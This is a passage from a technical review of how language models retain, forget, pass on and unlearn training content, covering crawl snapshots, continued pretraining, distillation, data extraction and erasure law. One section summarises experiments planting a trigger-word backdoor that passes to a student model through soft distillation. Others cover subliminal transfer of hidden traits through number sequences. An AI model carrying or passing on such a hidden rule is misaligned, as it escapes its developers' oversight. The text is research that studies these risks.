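To test whether later training erased content or only made it harder to retrieve, researchers need two models with the same history, except that only the first trained on the content. Once the content seems to have faded, they give both models the same further training, which must not include the content or a paraphrase of it, and test them again. If the first model improves more on that content than the second, without improving equally on similar material that neither has seen, it had retained something specific to the content. Kocyigit and Yildirim use a design close to this, with GSMPlus and HumanEval as the similar material.

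Outside researchers rarely have a second version of a commercial model trained without the suspect text. They can instead fine-tune the model on unrelated material, then test it on both the suspect text and a similar text from after its training cutoff. Cooper recommends this matched comparison for the book experiments because it accounts for any general improvement in the model's style.

A positive result from either experiment shows that the content was still there. A negative result is harder to interpret, because another kind of training might have brought the content back. In the one exception Kocyigit and Yildirim found, fine-tuning the smallest Qwen model did not restore a clear advantage on GSM8K, but reinforcement learning did. Researchers can be confident that content is gone only after several different attempts to revive it have failed, and the same is true when they test unlearning.

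Bordt and colleagues' early-contamination experiment would be a good setting for testing whether clean fine-tuning can recover content that seems forgotten. After training on 100 clean tokens per weight, their model had no measurable accuracy advantage on the questions it had seen 144 times. If clean fine-tuning restored that advantage, it would show that even long pretraining had hidden some of the content without erasing it. Failure across several kinds of fine-tuning would be the best evidence so far that ordinary training can make a language model lose such content.

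## What a refreshed dataset changes and what it repeats

The models Bordt and colleagues studied forgot test questions while training on text that no longer contained them. A company that updates a model seldom has such clean text. It usually adds newer crawl snapshots, which include many pages from the older ones. A fact, an error or a leaked test question can therefore re-enter the training data as long as its page stays online.

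### How snapshots become a training set

FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens of English web text, is a well-documented example. Its developers started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, filtered out unwanted web addresses and low-quality pages, and removed near-duplicates. In the last step, described in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), software compares documents by their five-word sequences, groups those that are nearly identical, and keeps one from each group.

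FineWeb's developers removed duplicates separately within each snapshot, so a page that was online for 20 snapshots can appear in the dataset 20 times. They had also tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, but models trained on the result performed worse. The remaining text had more advertisements, keyword lists and broken formatting than the text they had removed. Good pages probably stay online longer than bad ones, so removing repeated pages also removes much of the best text.

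Most web addresses in a new snapshot have been crawled before. In the snapshots that Öncel and colleagues used, from March 2024 to June 2025, only 30–40% of addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. Common Crawl reports this figure for whole snapshots, before any filtering. It only roughly indicates how much of the text is new, because a newspaper's front page changes daily at the same address, and an old article can move to a new one.

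New data makes up a far smaller share of the training set when a model is retrained from scratch on all the snapshots combined. Adding a 97th snapshot of average size to FineWeb would enlarge the dataset by about 1%, and only about a third of that addition would come from new web addresses.

### What happens to a correction

Suppose a history website gives the wrong date for a battle, and the page appears unchanged in 20 snapshots before the owner corrects it. If developers remove duplicates only within snapshots, the next training set contains the wrong date 20 times and the right date once. After *n* snapshots with the error and *k* with the correction, the correct version's share is

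*share* = *k* / (*n* + *k*)

With *n* = 20 and *k* = 1, the share is about 5%, and it takes another 19 snapshots to reach half.

The correction helps even less if other websites repeat the error. Suppose five of them state the wrong date in their own words, so the duplicate filter keeps their pages too. The first 20 snapshots contain the wrong date 120 times, and each later snapshot adds five more wrong dates and one right one. After 20 corrected snapshots, the right date accounts for only 8% of all mentions. Models also learn a fact best when its wording varies, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed.

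Removing duplicates across snapshots would even out these counts, but it could delete the correction. If the owner changes one word in a 1,000-word page, more than 99% of its five-word runs stay the same, so the filter may treat the corrected page as another copy of the old one. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk as a reason for removing duplicates only within each month by default. By contrast, duplicates were removed across all months in DCLM-Baseline, another public dataset.

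Real counts are less regular because Common Crawl samples the web without revisiting every page in each crawl, and developers may use only some snapshots or give trusted sources extra weight. In continued pretraining, the corrected page also has an advantage because the model trains on it last.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Besides its stated knowledge cutoff, a model has an effective cutoff on each subject, the date its knowledge of that subject best matches. Researchers can estimate that date by measuring the model's loss on dated versions of the same page. If the loss is lowest on the 2021 version of an encyclopedia article, the effective cutoff for that article is 2021, even if the training data runs to 2023.

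According to Öncel and colleagues, Jeffrey Cheng and others showed in *Dated Data* (2024) that models' effective cutoffs are often earlier than their stated ones. Li and colleagues, citing the same paper, say one cause is that new snapshots contain outdated pages. A 2019 article that is still online in 2023 may appear in many snapshots, always describing the world of 2019, while an article from late 2023 may appear in only one. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Bowen Zhao and others found that pretrained models mostly answered questions with knowledge from years before their cutoffs.

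### Eleven years of monthly updates

Li and colleagues tested whether developers could keep a model current by updating it with each new snapshot instead of retraining it. They used 114 monthly snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, training a model with about 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first and then updating it on the other 113 in date order. The updates used another 330 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion each.

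For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, each on all the snapshots available by then. The seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens altogether, 2.6 times as many as the updated model.

Some of the updated models trained only on the newest snapshot each month, while others also used replay. For update number *t*, the replay method gives a share *a* of the training tokens to the current month and divides the rest equally among the earlier months:

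*share of each earlier month* = (1 − *a*) / (*t* − 1)

With *a* = 1/2, the 101st snapshot gets half the tokens in its update, and each of the 100 earlier ones gets 0.5%. The team also tried *a* = 1/*t*, which gives every monthly snapshot the same share, so the newest one gets less than 1% by the last update.

The table shows the loss on general web text minus the loss of a reference model trained from scratch on all 114 snapshots. Lower figures are better. A declining learning rate means each update started at a lower peak rate than the one before.

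| Method | Earlier snapshots | Newest snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| No replay, declining learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Replay with *a* = 1/2, declining learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Replay with *a* = 1/*t*, declining learning rate | −0.003 | 0.050 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the models learned the newest text best but forgot much of the older text. A difference of 0.082 means the model gave a typical correct token about 8% less probability than the reference model. Compared with retraining every two years, replay with *a* = 1/2 did almost as well on older text and better on the newest, partly because the retrained model is often out of date.

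The saving in compute comes from continuing to train one model instead of starting again seven times. The updated model trained on twice as many tokens in total as the last of the retrained models. Replay greatly reduced forgetting, but when Li and colleagues trained both models on the same number of tokens, the updated model with replay still had a loss on earlier snapshots 0.025 higher than the reference, which was trained on everything at once.

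Replay also repeats unwanted content. Even when half of each update is new text (*a* = 1/2), the model can train more on old snapshots than on recent ones. Over the 113 updates, the first snapshot's small shares add up to about 2.7 times the tokens in one update, on top of the initial training. A snapshot from the middle of the series supplies about 0.85 times the tokens in one update, and the last supplies half.

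### When old data helps

Whether replay helps depends partly on how fast a subject changes. Li and colleagues tested the models on documentation for two programming libraries, NumPy, which dates from 1995, and PyTorch, released in 2016. On earlier versions of NumPy's documentation, replay with *a* = 1/2 lowered the loss relative to the reference model from 0.054 to 0.029. On PyTorch's documentation, it raised the relative loss from −0.020 to 0.020, and giving every month an equal share raised it to 0.106. Many of the replayed snapshots predated PyTorch, so they took up training that could have gone to relevant pages.

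Results on questions and answers from two online forums followed the same pattern. Replay helped with mathematics, where old answers remain useful, and hurt on Stack Overflow, a programming site whose subject matter changes faster.

The model trained without replay but with a declining learning rate retained facts better than the text of old web pages. One test measured loss only on names, in Wikipedia passages that had not changed between two successive versions of the encyclopedia. On earlier months, the model's loss was 0.010 above the reference, slightly better than the 0.013 from periodic retraining. On general web text from earlier snapshots, its loss was 0.058 above the reference.

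Li and colleagues suggest that models can learn such facts again from later snapshots. Even without replay, models often performed best on a given month's Wikipedia text years after training on that month's snapshot. Facts may take time to spread across the web, which would also help explain why effective cutoffs lag. But later versions of a model had also trained more overall, which could account for some of the improvement.

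In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed duplicates across ten-month periods. For models with replay and a declining learning rate, this lowered the relative loss on unchanged Wikipedia facts from 0.007 to 0.002 but raised it on NumPy's documentation from 0.036 to 0.078. They suspect that the filter removed too much of the already scarce text about code. If so, the repetition that preserves old errors also helps models retain knowledge of subjects that appear rarely in the data.

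### An update that seemed to improve old knowledge

Öncel and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a much shorter update. They continued pretraining six open-weight models, each with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on pages from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. They used only snapshots from after each model's cutoff and didn't deliberately replay older data. Most runs used 6 billion tokens.

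The team then tested the models on questions covering 2020 to mid-2025 from Daily Oracle, a set generated from daily news stories. They reported macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that averages performance over the possible answers, so a model can't do well by nearly always answering "yes". Scores rose by an average of 0.043 on events after the cutoff and 0.027 on events before it. Öncel and colleagues report that five of the six models improved on the earlier events, although the gain for one of those five, Llama 3.1 8B, rounds to zero. Each model's average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original level.

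Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on earlier events mainly to overlap between crawls. On this view, the new snapshots contained so many old pages that they acted as replay. Testing this would require training a second set of models without the overlapping pages, which they consider impractical because most developers keep their training data secret. But OLMo 2's training data is public, so researchers could at least try removing the pages that already appear in it.

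### How much of the gain is guessing

The average scores don't show how many individual answers changed. OLMo2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, had the largest net gain on true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff. After the update, its answers changed from wrong to right on 26.0% of all the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%, a net gain of 16.7 percentage points. However, another table in the paper lists its accuracy on the same questions as 62% before the update and 69% after, a gain of only 7 points. The two gains should be equal, so the true size is uncertain.

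A model that guesses at random on a true-or-false question before and after an update has a one-in-four chance of going from wrong to right and the same chance of going from right to wrong. If guessing caused every change from right to wrong, which happened on 9.3% of the questions, the model would have been guessing on about 37% of them. Guessing would then also account for 9.3 of the 26.0 points gained.

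Random guessing can't explain the remaining 16.7 points, but recovered facts are only one other possible explanation. On four-option questions about the same period, OLMo2-7B gained 7.8% and lost 5.7%. Averaged over all six models, the net gain on earlier events was about 5 points for true-or-false questions and only half a point for multiple choice. If the models had relearned many old facts, both formats should have benefited.

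Some of the models may simply favour one answer less than before. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, accuracy on the true-or-false questions rose from 59% to 63%, while macro-F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.63. A more even mix of the two answers would explain why macro-F1 rose more than accuracy.

The updated models also scored higher on questions about news published after the last training snapshot, which they could not have read. Their scores rose by an average of 0.028, almost exactly as much as on events before the cutoff. More recent background knowledge may have helped them predict later events. But the update may also have made them better at answering this kind of question, which could explain much of the apparent improvement on old facts.

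Öncel and colleagues compared 191 trained checkpoints and found that those that gained more correct answers also lost more, about 0.6 for each additional answer gained. They see this as a sign that facts share the same weights, so writing a new one disturbs others. Guessing would produce a similar pattern, since a model that changes more of its guesses will have more gains and more losses. The team could separate these explanations by asking each question in several wordings and counting a fact as known only if the model answers all of them correctly.

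### Why the two studies disagree

Overlap between crawls can't fully explain why Öncel and colleagues found so little forgetting. Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each month, so their later snapshots repeated old pages, but their models still forgot older text unless training included replay.

Öncel and colleagues trained OLMo2-7B on less than one new token per weight, whereas the models in *TiC-LM* received about 110. That amount is more than it took for Bordt and colleagues' models to lose the benefit of leaked test questions. OLMo2-7B also had a lower peak learning rate during the update, 0.000001 compared with 0.0001 for the basic method in *TiC-LM*, so each step probably changed its weights much less.

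The updates also covered different periods. Many pages from 2023 were still online in 2024 and 2025, but fewer pages from 2013 would have lasted until 2024, so overlap should protect old content well over one or two years and less well over a decade.

Finally, the teams measured different things. A model can answer a news question without being able to predict the layout, wording and advertisements of an old page, which all affect the loss on general web text. On Wikipedia facts, Li and colleagues also found little forgetting without replay. The two studies are compatible if later snapshots keep reinforcing widely repeated facts while the model gradually loses the text of pages that have vanished.

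Several short updates in a row did not cause severe forgetting either. Öncel and colleagues updated Llama 3.2 3B three times, each time with six months of snapshots. Its score on events before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.535. On events from the first half of 2025, its score rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same as after one update with all the data. Three rounds are far fewer than 113, but closer to the number a company might run before replacing a model.

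Whether unwanted content reappears in a refreshed dataset may depend largely on whether its page is still online. A private detail on a live page can be collected again in every new snapshot. Taking the page down stops new copies, but old snapshots still contain the detail, and a developer who uses replay or retrains from scratch may train on it again.

### Adding a fact and replacing one

A model can learn the winner of a new sports tournament without replacing anything it learned earlier, but to learn that a company has a new chief executive, it has to favor the new name over one that may have appeared thousands of times in its training data. The pages that give the old name were accurate when someone wrote them. Li and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal to put a date in front of each training text, which would let a model link each answer to a date.

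In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether updated facts replace outdated ones. They trained a model with 737 million weights on all of English Wikipedia as of February 2023, then on the parts of articles that changed in each of the next six months. They used GPT-3.5 to write questions about edited facts, each with an outdated answer and an updated one. One such edit changed Alaska's rank from 16th to 17th in a comparison of its size with that of independent countries.

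After the August update, the model gave the outdated answer to 2.10% of that month's questions and the updated answer to 2.05%. The February model had already given the updated answer to 2.33% of them, by guessing or from other knowledge, so the updates had not made the new answers more likely. When forced to choose between the two answers, updated models picked the outdated one more than half the time.

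This is weak evidence that old facts resist replacement, because the scores are very low. The February model gave the outdated answer to only 2.65% of the August questions, so it seems to have known few of the old facts. The questions were answerable, since a system that looked up Wikipedia passages before answering gave the updated answer 21.3% of the time and the outdated one 4.3%.

Kim and colleagues also found that edited passages produced much smaller gradients, and so smaller changes to the weights, than passages with entirely new information. They think this is because an edited passage is so similar to the old one that the model already predicts most of it. The few changed words may then have too little influence to displace the old answer. The model did especially badly on edited numbers and dates, giving almost no updated answers.

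Later research confirms that outdated answers are common but explains less about why. Li and colleagues cite DyKnow, a 2024 project that found outdated knowledge in commercial and open models, and answers that changed with the wording of the question. *TiC-LM* includes a test on changed Wikipedia passages, but it measures the loss on names in the new text. Öncel and colleagues ask models about new events. Neither study counts how often an updated model still gives the old answer to a question whose answer has changed, so it is unclear whether Kim and colleagues' finding applies to today's much larger models. Researchers could test this by comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers before and after an update, for facts that the model clearly knew beforehand.

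### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, though no such technique exists. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appeared in one column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the other, and software that ignored the gap between the columns would have joined them.

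*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the error to scans of two papers from the 1950s. A second likely source is confusion between the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning", which differ by a single dot. The phrase appeared in papers by Iranian researchers in 2017 and 2019.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

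GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so comparing the two doesn't prove this. The result for Claude is more informative because Anthropic's models are unlikely to share weights with OpenAI's. The phrase probably reached both through similar web data or through text that earlier models had written.

A model may complete a snippet without treating the technique as real. It may have memorised the garbled passage and still be able to explain that the phrase is a mistake. Newer models have probably trained on news coverage of the error as well as the papers containing it, but there seem to be no published tests of them. A useful test would ask for a definition of the phrase and also check whether the model uses it unprompted when describing ordinary laboratory work.

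Publishers have been slow to correct the papers. Elsevier at first told Retraction Watch that the phrase was an acceptable short form for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction. Even after a paper is corrected, old snapshots still contain the earlier version. Discarding every page that contains the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the error, as Snoswell and colleagues point out.

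## What passes from one model to another

Claude 3.5 may have learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from text that earlier models wrote. Developers also train models on other models' output deliberately, using a teacher model's output to train a student. The student can learn content that its developers removed from its own training documents. How much it learns depends on the kind of content and on whether it is trained on the teacher's probabilities or on the text the teacher generates.

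### Learning from probabilities and from text

In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, use a standard loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

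*loss* = *T*² × the sum over all tokens *v* of *P*(*v*) × ln(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

Here *P* is the teacher's probability for a token and *Q* is the student's. The loss is zero when they agree on every token. The temperature *T* flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. Borkar and colleagues set it to 2, which means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over 1,000 tokens. After flattening, the right token has a probability of only 0.24, so most of the comparison concerns the other tokens.

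In hard distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it with the ordinary next-token loss. A developer can use a commercial model as the teacher even if it doesn't provide its probabilities. If the teacher outputs a memorised passage, the student's training data contains a copy of it.

### How much memorised text a student inherits

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight Pythia model, the teacher, on a million short texts from a July 2025 web crawl. They then trained two 1.4-billion-weight Pythia models on the same texts, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with soft distillation from the teacher. They measured memorisation with the standard greedy-decoding test, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They repeated the experiment with two other model families.

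| Share of passages memorised | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Small model, ordinary training | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Small model, soft distillation | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not. It memorised 706 passages in total, 676 of which both other models had also memorised. These passages compress well, which usually means that they are repetitive. When the team removed all 706 and distilled again, the student memorised only four others.

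The Qwen3 student inherited more. It shared about 27% of the passages it had memorised, or roughly 700 in a million, only with its teacher. That is still less than 3% of the passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not.

The Pythia student had the same overall memorisation rate, 0.07%, with hard distillation as with soft, but hard distillation passed on 50 of the teacher's 1,955 memorised passages, nearly three times as many. Borkar and colleagues think ordinary training forces a small model to memorise passages that are too difficult for it, while soft distillation lets it remain uncertain. This can't fully explain the result for passages to which the teacher gives high probability, because the teacher's probabilities are then almost the same training target as the text itself. Temperature probably matters too, since raising it reduced memorisation further.

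The soft-distilled student also trained on the passages, so even the 18 may not have come from the teacher. A company that has deleted a passage from its data would want to know whether a student that never trains on it can still learn it from a teacher that did. The hard-distillation run comes closer to testing this, because the student received only the first 50 tokens of each original text and the teacher wrote the rest. Both runs tested only for exact wording, not for facts. Low inheritance may not be universal. Borkar and colleagues cite a 2025 machine translation study by Verna Dankers and Vikas Raunak in which students typically did inherit what their teachers had memorised.

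### Test knowledge in lists of numbers

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on knowledge of a benchmark through unrelated text. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and had them write either 3,000 number sequences or answers to 3,000 general questions. Students trained on the number sequences improved by an average of 3.2 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the test.

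Much of that gain may not come from the teacher's training on GPQA. In a control, the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on number sequences from a teacher that had not trained on the test. The student's score rose from 26.26% to 28.28% with this clean teacher and to 29.80% with the GPQA-trained one. The two teachers' students differed by only 3 questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. Random guessing on a four-option test would score 25%. With written answers instead of numbers, the difference was 10 questions, which is more suggestive, but most of the results come from a single training run.

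The effect was larger on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. After training on number sequences, the same student scored 56.31% with an ARC-trained teacher and 47.44% with a clean one, a difference of about 100 questions. The ARC-trained teacher had seen only ARC's separate training questions, so the student gained some ability at the task rather than leaked answers. The two Gemma students hardly improved. Mansurov and colleagues point out that the larger one already scored 89% and had little room to improve. But the smaller one started at 78%, well below its teacher's 89%.

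The type of distillation mattered more for a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. The team trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. Students trained on the teachers' text almost never learned the rule, but one student trained by soft distillation on general questions refused 85.5% of requests containing the trigger, up from 1.5% before training. The teacher's probabilities can therefore pass on a rule that never appears in its sampled text, even though hard distillation passed on more memorised passages in Borkar's experiment.

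### Subliminal learning

Mansurov's number sequences build on a finding that Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This transfer of a trait through seemingly unrelated data is called subliminal learning.

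The original experiments found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and others gave a mathematical reason. If both models start from the same weights, under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also moves its weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal signals in a particular direction, and that a student trained on numbers generated under that instruction learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. The directions differ between models, so numbers from one model may carry no useful signal for another.

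A shared base model now looks very helpful for passing on a preference, but not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small Pythia students on number sequences and compared each with controls whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points. With soft distillation, a preference passed between different base models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

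Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They saw no effect when they fine-tuned all the weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reply that full fine-tuning can also transfer a preference, but needs far more data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest set of LoRA weights. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning.

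Nief and colleagues found that one student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when the prompt included the standard instructions used in its fine-tuning, but in only 13% when it did not. As with memorised facts, a trait that doesn't appear under one prompt may appear under another.

A preference for owls is much simpler than a fact or a passage. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer more complex abilities between copies of the same model. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When they trained only one type of component in both the teacher and the student, the student reached 59.8%.

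Their other task was to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, an arbitrary rule that could not have appeared in the student's earlier training data. The teacher's predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text accounted for 38%, and those of a student trained on the text alone accounted for none. Even the student trained on the text alone had learned to answer in the right format, as four numbers. Some of the gain on ARC-Challenge might likewise come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

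None of these experiments tested whether a private detail or a paragraph can pass through unrelated text. The random-network result suggests that arbitrary information passes poorly unless the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. However, the conditions that favour subliminal learning are common. For example, teacher and student share their starting weights when a company uses an old assistant to write example answers for a new one built on the same base model.

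### Models that recite their post-training data

A teacher can pass its training data to a student more directly by writing it out. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat. Developers add these markers in post-training, and the model wrote questions and answers like those in its post-training data. The team generated a million such texts and looked for the closest match to each in the real data.

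Barbero and colleagues compared texts by meaning, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers, and counted a text as memorised if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1. In one example, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed most of the wrong answer options. The pair scored 0.99 for meaning but only 0.70 for matching characters. The researchers estimate that character matching would miss at least nine-tenths of the memorised material. That estimate needs a control, because two problems of a standard type can be very similar in meaning even if they were written independently. The researchers could compare the generated texts with similar questions that OLMo 2 never trained on.

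Some matches were word for word. For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, reproduced a polynomial division problem from its training set. This was unexpected because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to reproduce the questions. Yet after training, the model was more likely to generate many of the questions, in some cases with the probability rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

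The team also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on about 930,000 generated examples filtered with Gemini 2.5. The resulting model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 50.3% on a test of following instructions, while a model fine-tuned on the original data scored 73.8% and 66.2%. The generated examples were therefore useful for training, but the scores don't show how much of the material was recited, because new examples written by a capable model might have worked equally well.

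A developer who trains a student model on another model's text may thus be training it partly on that model's post-training data, including any test questions it contains. But Barbero and colleagues used a special prompt that commercial services normally don't allow, and they didn't measure how often models reproduce such data in response to ordinary requests.

### Whether separate models memorise the same text

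Two models can also hold the same passage because each learned it from the same source. Models in the same family usually share passages this way. Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that a model with 6 billion weights had memorised 94% of the sequences memorised by one with 125 million. Borkar and colleagues report that the 12-billion-weight Pythia teacher had memorised about 80% of what the ordinary 1.4-billion-weight model had.

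Borkar and colleagues found no overlap between the passages memorised by different model families, although they had fine-tuned Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on the same texts. That result is hard to accept as it stands. The OLMo 2 teacher memorised 8.90% of a million passages and the Qwen3 teacher 3.45%, so they would have about 3,070 in common even if each had memorised passages at random. All three families also favoured compressible text, which should raise the overlap. Each family splits text into tokens differently, so a 50-token prefix ends at a different word in each, which may have prevented matches. Text that one family had memorised was also hard for the others to predict, which is separate evidence that the families do differ in what they memorise. Repeating the comparison with passages cut at the same words would show how much of the difference remains.

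Research on famous books suggests the opposite. In the plot-summary experiments by Liu and colleagues, the amount recovered from each book was highly correlated between GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.90 or more, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The models also reproduced many of the same words, and the overlap between two models was 90–97% as large as the overlap between repeated outputs of one model. Part of this similarity may come from the method, since all three models received the same summaries and most of the matches were very short. Cooper and colleagues also found that open-weight models of similar size from different organisations had memorised different amounts of the same book. This can happen even when the models memorise the same books best.

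One conjecture is that the number of copies might reconcile these results. A bestseller appears in so many places that every large corpus probably contains enough copies for a model to memorise it. The texts in Borkar's experiment came from a collection without duplicate documents, and the models trained on each text only three to five times. With so few repetitions, small differences between models, such as how they split words into tokens or whether their pretraining data included the same page, could determine which passages each one memorises.

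Some evidence fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the website Goodreads were recovered more fully, with a correlation of 0.70. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied six model families whose memorisation rates differed up to 100-fold. In most of them, memorised sequences consisted of similarly common tokens, although some rare sequences were memorised and some common ones were not. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared sequences that were at first equally easy for a Pythia model to learn. The ones it later memorised shared much more text with the rest of the fine-tuning data than the others did.

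None of these studies varied the number of copies and then compared model families. Researchers could test the conjecture by inserting passages into a corpus, each a random number of times, and training one model from each of two families on it from scratch. If the conjecture is right, the passages the two models memorise should overlap little among those inserted a few times and almost completely among those inserted many times.

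## Deleting the data and training again

The surest way to remove a passage from a model is to delete it from the training corpus and retrain from scratch. Even this often removes less information than it seems to, because other documents may contain the same information.

### What counts as removal

Suppose a newspaper article describes a man's divorce, and he asks a company to remove the article from its language model. The company could supply a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the article, make sure that users can't get the article or its story out of the model, or do only what the law requires. It can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others.

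The most precisely defined kind of removal makes a model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines a method as removing a record if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained without that record. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different weights and process the text in different orders, so they produce different models.

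A looser definition allows a stated tolerance. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, relates it to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much any one record can affect a result. For every set of possible models, it requires that

*P*(removal gives a model in the set) ≤ e^*ε* × *P*(retraining gives one) + *δ*

and that the same holds with removal and retraining exchanged. If *ε* and *δ* are both zero, the match is exact. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Nobody has settled how small these numbers should be. The guarantee also weakens as requests accumulate, at best with the square root of their number, so 100 requests would weaken it about tenfold.

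A model retrained without the article meets even the exact definition, but it may still describe the divorce if a blog post in the remaining training data also described it. A model can also stop reciting text that its weights still hold, as the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B mostly did with books.

Outsiders can't confirm an exact removal by inspecting the weights, because different datasets can produce the same model. If several points lie on a straight line, for example, deleting one doesn't change the best-fitting line. Liu concludes that even an exact removal may be impossible to audit from the weights alone. An auditor would need to observe or trust the training procedure instead.

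### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a model isn't anonymous, the right to erasure can extend to the model as well as the dataset. If a developer has used data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model.

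Copyright law also raises the question of whether a model's weights are a copy of a work. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. American courts have not yet ruled on this. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect the law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright cases.

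On that view, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, which it can reproduce from the opening words, but not a copy of *Sandman Slim*. A developer might also satisfy copyright law by making a book hard to extract, even if the weights still contained most of it.

### Training on shards

Retraining without the record meets the exact definition by construction, so researchers judge other methods against it. But deleting one email takes as much computation as deleting a million. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of retraining that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

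The developer splits the data at random into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. No information passes between the models during training. To answer a question, the system combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Each record affects only one model, so to delete a record, the developer retrains only that model without it.

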